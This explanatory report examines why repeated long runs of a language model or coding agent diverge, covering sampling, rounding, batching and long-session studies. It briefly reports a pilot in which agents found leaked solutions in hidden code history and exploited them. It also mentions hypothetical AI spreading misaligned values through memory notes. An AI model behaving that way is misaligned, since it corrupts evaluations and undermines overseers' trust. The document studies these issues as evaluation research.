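# How small random differences grow into large behavioural differences over long contexts in language models

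## The argument and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which are programs that carry out a task by issuing commands to other software. Each pass through the network adds only one word or piece of a word, so a paragraph takes many passes, and each pass takes in everything the model has written so far. Chance usually affects which piece is added at each step. Small random differences early in a long job might therefore grow until two runs of the same model, given the same instructions, behave quite differently. Several researchers think this happens, or expect that it will, but whether they are right depends on some details of how models generate text.

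### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

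The program then has to pick a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one, but the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy case, "all" has a 44% chance of being drawn and "that" has an 8% chance.

A setting called temperature controls how much the die matters. The program divides every score u by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

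p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

For the four words, that gives:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is what engineers mean by "temperature 0". Two runs at temperature 0 often produce different text because of the way large computers order their arithmetic, although in theory the text should be identical.

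The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and the network runs again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the whole loop in one line:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ) / T),  sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

Here sₙ is the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token, including its own earlier output. The function z gives the scores for that context, and the symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The second half of the line forms the new context by adding the new token to the end of the old one.

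A model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it writes. So if two runs of one model have different probabilities for their fifty-thousandth token, the difference comes almost entirely from the preceding text. Within the generation loop, only the context can preserve an earlier random difference. The context also only gets longer, so, as Farid points out, the process never returns to an earlier state. A model "stuck in a loop" repeats its recent tokens, but its context keeps growing.

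### What a long run looks like

In this report, a run is one continuous stretch of generation from a starting prompt, with everything the model writes kept in its context. Runs can now be very long. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists a context limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5, which can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single reply. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be roughly 2,500 pages.

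The most familiar long run is a conversation, where each reply becomes part of the input for the next, along with whatever the user types. In a long chain of reasoning, the model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, without any user input along the way. By the end, most of the context can be the model's own text.

An agent that works for hours is the most complicated case. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes such a run as a repeating step. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ and writes a response Gₖ, which may contain a command such as a file search. The surrounding software runs the command and returns a result Rₖ. The full record of the run is then C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ and so on, joined end to end. The model doesn't write the results, but what it writes determines which results it receives. An agent that searches one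 folder reads different files from an agent that searches another, so a difference in phrasing can change what information the agent gets. If the agent also edits those files, part of the difference is stored on disk, outside the context, and a later command may read it back in.

Real products don't keep the whole context. In ordinary multi-turn chats, the system Anthropic documents drops the model's earlier private reasoning from later turns. When a conversation nears the context limit, a procedure called compaction replaces the older part with a summary, and developers can also clear old tool results. Any of these might erase an early random difference. A summary might also preserve and strengthen it, for instance by recording the tentative guess "the bug is in the parser" as a settled fact. Bjarnason and colleagues studied only agents whose context is never cut, and left compaction to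 future work.

### The argument in four premises

With that machinery in place, the argument is short.

1. Runs that start identically come to differ by chance.
2. The difference stays in the context and affects what follows.
3. The model tends to do more of what it has already done.
4. Nothing pulls it back fast enough.

Therefore, runs of the same model from the same start differ more from each other as they get longer. The spread between runs is the size of this difference at a given point.

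Suppose two runs of a model review the same novel, chapter by chapter. In the first chapter, one run happens to write "this scene fails" and the other "this scene could work harder". Either remark is normal for the model. But by chapter two, the first run's context reads like the work of a harsh critic and the second's like that of a tactful one, and in ordinary text harsh critics stay harsh. If each verdict pushes the next a little further in the same direction, then by chapter 30, the first run is advising the author to give up and the second is recommending the book to readers.

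Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, since any temperature well above zero satisfies it. The second is less secure, because the loop guarantees that the token stays in the context but not that it matters. Two runs can have no sentence in common and both be polite, competent and right. The argument holds only if the difference reaches behaviour, such as tone, strategy, error rate or willingness to refuse. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) states the strong version: "A single word can send generation down a completely different path." It adds that each new token narrows what the text can still go on to mean. Both points are plausible, but "can" leaves open how often this happens, and surely most words in most texts don't have that effect.

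Self-reinforcement, the third premise, would make small differences large. Without it, they might still accumulate, but slowly, much as people taking steps in random directions scatter slowly across a field because many of their steps cancel. Self-reinforcement tilts each step towards the direction of the last one. The simplest case is a model that starts repeating a phrase, where every repeat makes another more likely. Farid pictures this as a well that gets deeper for as long as the text stays in it. Extending the idea from phrases to something like harshness requires a much broader claim. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) goes part of the way by proposing that models fall into "self-reinforcing stylistic regimes" as they write, but it offers this mechanism to explain patterns of style, and the passage does not discuss runs separating.

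Most of the disagreement ought to be about the fourth premise. Many things could act as a restoring force, which is anything that pulls behaviour back towards its usual level after a deviation. The original instructions are still in the context, and training has given the model strong habits. A user may complain, or a failed test may show the agent that its theory of the bug was wrong. The words "fast enough" make the premise a comparison of two rates, so a restoring force can exist and still be too slow to stop a deviation from growing.

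Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, shows how much the argument depends on that comparison. Like the argument, Horváth starts from the fact that each output becomes part of the next input, so chance effects can accumulate. But Horváth then assumes that the distance between two runs shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step while chance adds a little back. Under that assumption, the distance settles around a constant level, so the runs never become identical but are no further apart after 100,000 tokens than after 10,000. Someone who rejects the fourth premise therefore only has to hold that the gap stops widening at some point, not that long runs all come out alike.

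### Growing spread and shared drift

It is easy to confuse the conclusion with a different claim about long runs. Take many runs of one model, all starting out equally blunt:

If the runs show growing spread, half might have become blunter and half gentler after two hundred exchanges, whereas if they show shared drift, every run would have become blunter.

The argument concerns runs growing apart from each other, rather than all shifting in the same direction. For example, bluntness might be scored from 0 to 10, with every run starting at 5. If half the runs finish at 7 and half at 3, they have grown apart, but their average is still 5. If they all finish at 7, the average has risen by two points and the runs are as alike as when they started. Someone who watched a single run go from 5 to 7 could not tell which had happened without starting the same run many times and comparing the endings.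 Both can also happen together, with every run getting blunter but some much more so than others.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, draw nearly the same line when they split a model's errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeated attempts share, and variance is the part that differs between attempts. They correspond closely but not exactly to drift and spread, because measuring error requires a correct answer. Bluntness has no correct value, and runs can spread out without any of them being wrong. They also give a general reason to expect variance. Language models, they write, are "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers". Left alone, the loop follows some path through possible texts, and training is needed to make that path lead reliably to a goal. This makes the argument's conclusion less surprising, but it doesn't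 show whether the paths keep separating.

A developer who tests ten long runs will probably notice a drift that all of them share, and can then try to train it out, but may easily miss a behaviour that appears in only one run in a thousand.

Self-reinforcement can also make runs either diverge or drift in the same direction. If the first random shift is equally likely to go either way, feedback drives the runs apart. But if the model already leans slightly towards bluntness, the same feedback can make all the runs blunter. Evidence that a model imitates its own earlier output therefore supports the third premise but does not settle the conclusion.

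### Who has made the argument

Bjarnason and colleagues come closest to stating the argument in full. They ran coding agents repeatedly on the same tasks and looked at where the runs first diverged. They describe a "butterfly effect" in which one different token changes the probabilities of later tokens, and the change can then affect the agent's commands, their results and finally whether the agent succeeds. They are less consistent about length. In one place they "expect" longer runs to be more likely to diverge in meaning, and in their conclusion they say that cascading effects "may amplify" their findings on longer tasks, which they leave for future work. Between these two passages, however, they state without qualification that longer runs show amplified variance. It is fairer to read this as an expectation, since they did not set out to measure how variance changes as a run gets longer.

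*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a theoretical letter, makes a firmer claim. It argues that the first difference comes from tiny rounding effects in parallel computing, and that the network's chaotic dynamics amplify this noise into unpredictable behaviour. Chaos in the technical sense means that small differences grow exponentially, which is a much stronger claim than that small differences sometimes matter. *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (Carson, 2025) is at the tentative end. It presents a mathematical model of bias that amplifies itself during reasoning, and Carson asked readers not to cite it until experiments were available.

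An older and better-known argument sounds similar. LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, supposed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, this probability is about 37% for a thousand tokens and under 1% for five thousand. LeCun concluded without hedging that the problem is not fixable without a major redesign.

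LeCun's argument is about correctness, though, which is separate from spread. A hundred runs could all make the same mistake and fail with no spread, or they could all succeed with plenty of spread by finding different valid proofs. The formula also doesn't include self-reinforcement, since e stays the same however many errors came before.

The two arguments share a weak point. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from, particularly when a checker inspects the output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models revise their earlier readings partway through a text, so the chance of error sometimes falls. Both replies say, in effect, that something brings a run back after it drifts, which counts against the fourth premise about as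 much as against LeCun's argument.

Two other related arguments place the feedback in more lasting parts of a system than the context. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an AI which starts out behaving as its developers intend will generally stop doing so after enough successive changes to its weights or memory, even if the developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed, unreliable tests. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be inaccurate or unproblematic. It describes movement in one direction, so it resembles shared drift.

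Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that only occasionally has an unwanted aim, and then leaves notes in a long-term memory that later copies read. This could make a rare disposition common, a risk the post describes as "currently speculative". The feedback is much like that in the third premise, but if many runs read the same memory, it might well make them more alike.

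## Behaviour under a fixed prompt and behaviour over a long run

In most tests of a language model, a tester sends the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and scores the replies. A thousand repetitions give a good estimate of how the model behaves right after that prompt. The estimate may be badly wrong for the same model fifty thousand tokens into a job, because the model is then responding to a different context.

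### Two distributions

Let x be the prompt and y the reply, or a feature of the reply that can be scored, such as whether it is blunt. Fixed-prompt behaviour is the distribution p(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible value of y when x is the model's only input.

Later in a run, the model also reads a history h, which is everything that has entered the context since the prompt. The model's behaviour at that point is p(y | x, h). Different runs have different histories, so long-run behaviour is an average over all the histories that a run might have produced by then:

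p_long(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) p(y | x, h)

Here p(h | x) is the probability that a run starting from x ends up with history h.

Every fresh reply is sampled with an empty history. If a trait appears in 10% of fresh replies, a sample of a thousand will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of that rate, and a sample of a million will give an almost exact one. But extra replies only improve the estimate of p(y | x), and don't measure how the model behaves after any other history.

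The distribution p(y | x, h) is in effect fixed-prompt behaviour for a much longer prompt. A tester who has a history can paste it in and sample as many replies as they like, though with an agent they must also restore its files. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that researchers can't do this with people, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. It is harder to sample histories as often as they would actually occur. The model writes much of h itself, so in general the only way to sample from p(h | x) is to let the model run many times.

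### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if a reply shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be the history, which varies by chance from run to run. The law of total variance splits the variation in Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | H)] + Var(E[Y | H])

The within-run part, E[Var(Y | H)], measures how unpredictable the next reply remains once the history is known, averaged over histories. The between-run part, Var(E[Y | H]), measures how much the rate of the trait varies across histories.

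Suppose the trait appears in 10% of fresh replies. After a long run, the rate is 2% in half the histories and 18% in the other half. The average is still 10%, and the total variance is still 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But each rate is now 0.08 from the average, so 0.08² = 0.0064 of the variance is between runs. The table adds an extreme case.

| Situation | Within-run part | Between-run part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
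| Every history gives 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Half give 2%, half give 18% | 0.0836 | 0.0064 | 0.09 |
| One in ten gives 100%, the rest give 0% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The extreme case is lock-in, where a run's history makes a behaviour so likely that the run rarely or never leaves it. Urn models, in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely next time, can produce similar splits between runs that start identically.

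The between-run variance of 0.0064 is only 7% of the total, but half the runs show the trait nine times as often as the other half. Over twenty further replies at these rates, a run with a 2% rate has about a one-in-three chance of showing the trait at least once, while a run with an 18% rate has a 98% chance.

Testing with fresh replies wouldn't reveal any of this, because fresh replies all share one history. Taking a single reply from the end of each of a thousand long runs wouldn't reveal it either. A yes-or-no trait with an average of 10% always has a variance of 0.09, so the result would be the same in all three rows. The tester needs at least two replies sampled separately from the same history. Both replies show the trait 1% of the time in the top row, 1.64% in the middle row and 10% in the bottom row. The excess over 1% equals the between-run part of the variance.

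Evaluators already use this formula for a different purpose. Wang uses it to separate differences between test questions from differences between fresh answers to one question. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, do the same for agents that attempt M tasks N times each. The variance of the average score is then

(τ² + w / N) / M

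where τ² is the variance between tasks and w is the average variance within a task. Extra attempts at the same tasks shrink only w / N, so they can't make up for having too few tasks.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a correction for treating grouped results as independent, and it works equally well when the groups are histories instead of tasks. In the 2% and 18% example, a thousand replies, each from a separate run, estimate the average rate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the thousand replies come from ten runs, a hundred from each, the standard error is 2.7 points. The correction in this case is a factor of eight in the variance. Someone who studied one very long run would conclude that the rate was 2% or 18%, not the average of 10%, however many replies they collected.

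### What changes as a context grows

A model may behave differently late in a run for any of four reasons. The context is longer, which may make relevant information harder to find, whatever the text contains. The user or the environment has added material, such as a complaint or a failed test. The model has added text, which it may imitate. The original instructions have also become a smaller share of the context. A 200-token instruction makes up 20% of a 1,000-token context but only 0.02% of a million-token one.

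Context length increases in much the same way in every run, so on its own it should mostly cause drift that the runs share. The model's own text and the results of its commands differ from run to run, so they are the most natural source of growing spread. Weaker instructions might add to the spread indirectly, by no longer pulling the runs back toward similar behaviour.

The influence of the opening instructions may not fade steadily. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models new documents at each turn and asked for an updated summary every time. The models cited documents from the first and last turns more than those from the middle. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for the second and third turns. This suggests that the start of a context may keep more influence than its share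 of the tokens implies, although the experiment tested documents rather than instructions.

### Replays, branches and filler

Ordinary long runs change all four things at once, so researchers have to hold some of them still.

The simplest method is to freeze a recorded run and sample the next reply many times, which gives p(y | x, h) for that history. Doing this for histories from many runs gives both parts of the variance. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a related method in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They asked models the same personality questions in 250 different orders, mostly at temperature 0, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context. With almost no randomness in the sampling, most of the variation in the answer to a given question must come from what preceded it. Keeping the conversation history could widen the spread of answers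 considerably, mainly in small models. However, the experimenters made the histories differ by shuffling the questions, so the result shows that history matters but not that chance alone would produce such different histories.

A second method is to restore a run's exact state at one point and branch several runs from it, so any differences between them must have arisen after that point. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) applies this to a simulated committee discussion. The experimenters restored the discussion to just before one reply, nudged the model's internal state during that reply and let the discussion continue to a final decision. Sixteen continuations without a nudge reproduced the original exactly, so the nudge must have caused any differences in the other runs. In 15 branches where the model had been nearly undecided between two tokens, the later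 text always changed, but the final decision changed in only three.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced single replies in recorded conversations and replayed the user's later messages. They then reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. A different ending after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the difference, unless an unedited replay ends the same way as the original conversation.

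Replaying the user's messages stops the user's reactions from confusing the comparison, but a real user would have responded differently to a different reply. A replay therefore leaves out some of the user's influence, which may reduce the differences between runs if users tend to correct the model, or increase them if users tend to encourage it.

Experimenters can also replace a model's earlier replies with another model's to test whether it follows its own text in particular or any text in that position. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), models took over shopping tasks that another model had begun. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote 3.8 words per search query when it continued its own history, and one with 27 billion wrote 8.2. When each inherited the other's history, its query length moved about 85% to 94% of the way towards the other's. So the feedback probably doesn't depend on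 the model recognising its own text, at least for habits this simple.

Length-matched filler separates the effect of the content of a model's earlier replies from the effect of their length. Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original word count. Across 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the long version by 0.068. Shortening the history therefore explains little of the gain. The control is imperfect because the same number of words can be a different number of tokens, and a page of "Acknowledged" is unusual input for a model.

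### The same task, whole or in pieces

In their main experiment, Laban and colleagues gave models the same tasks in two ways, either complete in one message or spread over several turns. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be until the boy is ready, then adds one fact per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and 600 tasks of six types, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. With ten attempts at each, it produced more than 200,000 conversations.

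Models' scores fell by 39% on average when they received the task in pieces, one at a time. They kept about 95% of their original score when the same pieces arrived together as a list, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues then measured how much scores varied across the ten attempts at each task. They call the 90th-percentile score the model's aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad attempts at the same task.

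The paper uses a hypothetical example to explain why it separates aptitude from unreliability. A model starts by solving the same nine out of ten tasks every time, and its average then falls from 90% to 60%. It might now solve six tasks every time and the other four never, which would make its aptitude 60% and its unreliability zero. Or it might solve each of the original nine about two times in three, which would leave its aptitude at 90% but raise its unreliability to 90%. The real results look more like the second case.

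The 112% rise in unreliability is part of the same problem as the lower average. Answers in four of the six task types are either right or wrong, so a model that goes from nearly always succeeding to sometimes succeeding must become less reliable by this measure. The useful finding is that the model fails on some attempts at a task and succeeds on others, rather than failing every attempt at certain tasks.

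Another comparison shows that the conversation history itself causes part of the drop in scores. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the pieces came in one message and 59.1 when they came one by one. When the user repeated all the pieces at the end of the piecemeal conversation, the model scored 76.6. That last message contained all the information the model needed, so missing information can't explain the remaining 14-point gap.

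The model's early guesses are a likely cause. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher with the latest first attempts than with the earliest, although some of the difference could be because certain tasks both lead to early guesses and are harder.

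If small differences kept compounding, models should be much less reliable on a task split across eight turns than on one split across two. Laban and colleagues tested this with 31 tasks and two models. Reliability dropped as soon as the task was split in two, and splitting it further made little difference. That looks more like a single early mistake than steady growth, though eight turns is a short conversation.

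The fall isn't universal either. Two models that translated a document a few sentences at a time did about as well as when they saw it whole, presumably because each part can be translated almost separately. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap that comes from incomplete instructions. Newer models still have a gap. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, against 19.3 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best score on whole tasks, but not the smallest fall. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) likewise finds that the highest-scoring models aren't necessarily the most robust over several turns on questions that require combining several facts. Someone who ranks models by their fixed-prompt scores may therefore pick the wrong one for long conversations.

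### Agents that never start afresh

Agents can be tested over much longer histories. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks, graded the same way, either in a fresh session for each task or one after another in a long session where the conversation and the agent's own files carried over. They used 420 software problems, in sequences of up to 40, and 255 tasks on a simulated phone with email, contacts and a calendar, in sequences of up to 20. The agents attempted each software problem three times and each phone task five times, and repeat attempts at a task in the long format took place in separate long sessions.

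The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in fresh sessions, then in long ones. Of the phone tasks, it includes only those where the agent had to take actions, such as changing a calendar.

| Model and tasks | Average | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software | 53.8 → 53.6 | 60.2 → 60.2 | 44.5 → 36.9 |
| Opus 4.6, software | 51.0 → 50.2 | 56.2 → 57.4 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
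| DeepSeek v4 Pro, software | 50.4 → 44.3 | 59.0 → 56.4 | 41.2 → 30.5 |
| GPT-5.4, phone actions | 70.9 → 68.2 | 89.5 → 89.5 | 47.4 → 33.7 |

GPT-5.4's average on software hardly changed, but the share of problems it solved on every attempt fell by 7.6 percentage points. The exact size of that fall is doubtful, because the reported long-session average is 53.6%, while the other two long-session figures in the same row allow at most 52.4%. Still, the share of tasks solved on every attempt fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. The exception was GPT-5.4 on phone searches, where the share rose by five points.

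This is close to the worked example, in which the average stays the same while the runs differ more, but it doesn't quite establish that the between-run part is larger. Each session attempts each task only once, so the results can't show whether some histories make a task easier than others do or every history leaves the agent equally likely to fail. Finding out would require attempting the same task several times from a frozen copy of each session. Froger and colleagues built nearly this set-up to train a smaller model. They saved about 1,600 long sessions and sampled eight continuations from each.

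They also give an example of an early choice that lasts. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks, where the address book might have more than 130 entries. Across 1,574 attempts that used such scripts, attempts succeeded 77.2% of the time when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7% when it checked that it had fetched everything. These figures are not adjusted for differences between models or tasks, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

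Tests in fresh sessions can miss a behaviour entirely, as happened in a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results. A set-up mistake had left the correct solutions in the code's hidden history. Agents in long sessions found them during the early tasks and were succeeding 100% of the time by the third task. No agent in a fresh session did this, because each reset erased what it had discovered.

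Training can improve a model's performance in fresh sessions while worsening it in long ones. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on separate tasks. In fresh sessions, the share of phone actions it completed in all five attempts rose from 66.3% to 74.7%, but in long sessions the share fell from 60.0% to 57.9%. Training on sequences of tasks in long sessions improved both shares.

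These experiments give less evidence about which of the four changes is responsible. Froger and colleagues let the software agents keep up to about 900,000 tokens of raw history, instead of summarising it near 200,000, and all three models did worse. The longer context also contained more of the agent's own text and more old command results, so length may not be the cause. On the phone tasks, the agents were already writing less by the second task, when the context was still far from full.

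If the argument is right, differences should also grow as a session goes on. On the phone tasks, Froger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's position in the sequence and how much its result changed. This is some evidence against steady growth, but they compared success in long and fresh sessions, and runs can move further apart without succeeding more or less often.

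## How two identical runs first come apart

Runs that start identically come to differ by chance for two reasons. Programs usually pick each token at random, and computers round the numbers behind the probabilities slightly differently from run to run. Either is enough to make two texts differ within a page or so. It is harder to say how often the difference matters.

### Random draws

If a model gives token i a probability pᵢ, two runs that draw independently will both pick that token with probability pᵢ². The chance that they pick the same token, whichever it is, is therefore

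Σᵢ pᵢ²

In the four-word example at temperature 1, the chance that two runs pick the same word is 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², or about 0.33, so they would differ at that point about two times out of three. Most tokens are much more predictable. For example, the second half of a long word often has only one plausible candidate. But even if two runs have an average 95% chance of agreeing on each token, they have only about an 8% chance of writing the same first 50 tokens.

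Programs can make the draws repeatable by starting the random number generator from the same number, called a seed. At temperature 0 there are no draws, so the seed doesn't matter. In both cases the text should be the same every time, as long as the model's scores are the same.

### Rounding on a busy server

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1253.4 but is stored as 1250. The size of the rounding error depends on the order in which the numbers are added. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another demonstration, a program added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different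 totals, although the true sum is zero.

A language model adds up a huge number of products for every token. Thinking Machines argues that identical runs of text generation differ mostly for reasons other than the common explanation, which is that many processors work on these sums at once and finish in an unpredictable order. When a graphics processor repeated the same large multiplication a thousand times, the results matched to the last bit.

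The order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same replies twice, but users can't control what everyone else sends, so the result looks random to them.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

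The 1,000 replies included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so the 992 that agreed on Queens must have split repeatedly later on. The engineers then swapped in routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. Batching therefore explains all the variation in this test. The new routines are slower, however. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

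### How rounding changes a word

Rounding errors are tiny, and most of them change nothing. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for one to change a token. Let z(a) be the score of the leading token and z(b) the score of a rival, and let Δz be the amount by which a different way of doing the arithmetic changes each score. The rival overtakes the leader if and only if

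Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The right-hand side is the top token's lead over another token. If the lead is 0.02, and rounding lowers the top token's score by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.02, the other token now scores higher. If the lead is 5, the same rounding doesn't change which token scores higher.

Du and colleagues tested this by running the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and BF16, which keeps fewer significant digits. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, changing the format moved a typical score by about 0.026. At the points where the two texts split, the median gap between the top two tokens' scores was practically zero, and in 30 of 59 cases the two were exactly tied. Where the texts agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. The rounding error inside the network was no larger in the cases that split, so the splits depended on how close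 the top two scores were.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical case. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The six-point lead on the first set-up corresponds to a score difference of only 0.125. In BF16, scores between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step was probably enough to remove the lead.

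Near-ties are also common. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, compared several ways of running a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all of which would give the same text if the arithmetic were exact. Running prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 69% of replies within 128 tokens. Repeating the one-at-a-time method changed none. All 296 of the first differences they examined occurred where the top token led by 0.375 or less. About 11% of all positions had a lead that small, or roughly 14 in a 128-token reply.

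### Do longer texts diverge more?

To find out whether these changes affect test results, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups combining two kinds of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. Two of the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and the other two answer more directly. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on a hard mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and an easier set of problems (MATH500). FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

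| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first reasoning model's answers to a given AIME problem also varied in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the set-ups, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5.

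Yuan and colleagues say that small early differences cascade through long chains of reasoning. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which by itself allows much more variation in length. The reasoning models also had many near-ties, so they may simply have had more chances to diverge. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a standard deviation of nine points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the reasoning models' accuracy was only slightly more variable than the other models'.

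Du and colleagues tested length more directly and concluded that, over the range they tested, divergence doesn't increase with reasoning length alone. They had expected longer chains of reasoning to diverge more often because they contain more near-ties. On short arithmetic problems, where answers averaged about 170 tokens, TinyLlama wrote identical text in both formats for 41% of problems, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 31%. On harder problems, where answers averaged roughly 440 to 600 tokens, the figures were 44% and 30%.

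It is easy to read too much into this finding, because the 44% comes from only 50 harder problems and could plausibly be anything from 31% to 58%. The two sets of problems also differ in more than length. Within a single pair of texts, the chance that they have split can rise but not fall as they get longer, because a first difference can't be undone. Khan and Kumar R saw this chance rise when they had their model check several guessed tokens at once, a common way of speeding up generation. This had changed 32% of the replies by token 64 and 60% by token 128. Du and colleagues suggest that their rates had already levelled off.

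More importantly, this measure counts two texts as different whether they differ in one adjective or in everything. It shows when two runs diverge but not how much they differ afterwards, and the argument about long runs depends on the latter.

### Sixty thousand agent runs

Bjarnason and colleagues conducted the largest study of where runs diverge and whether the outcome changes. They tested coding agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems that automated tests can check. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

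Developers often run such a benchmark once and report the percentage of tasks solved. Over ten repetitions, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One agent scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who announces a two-point improvement after a single run of each version may have measured only random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

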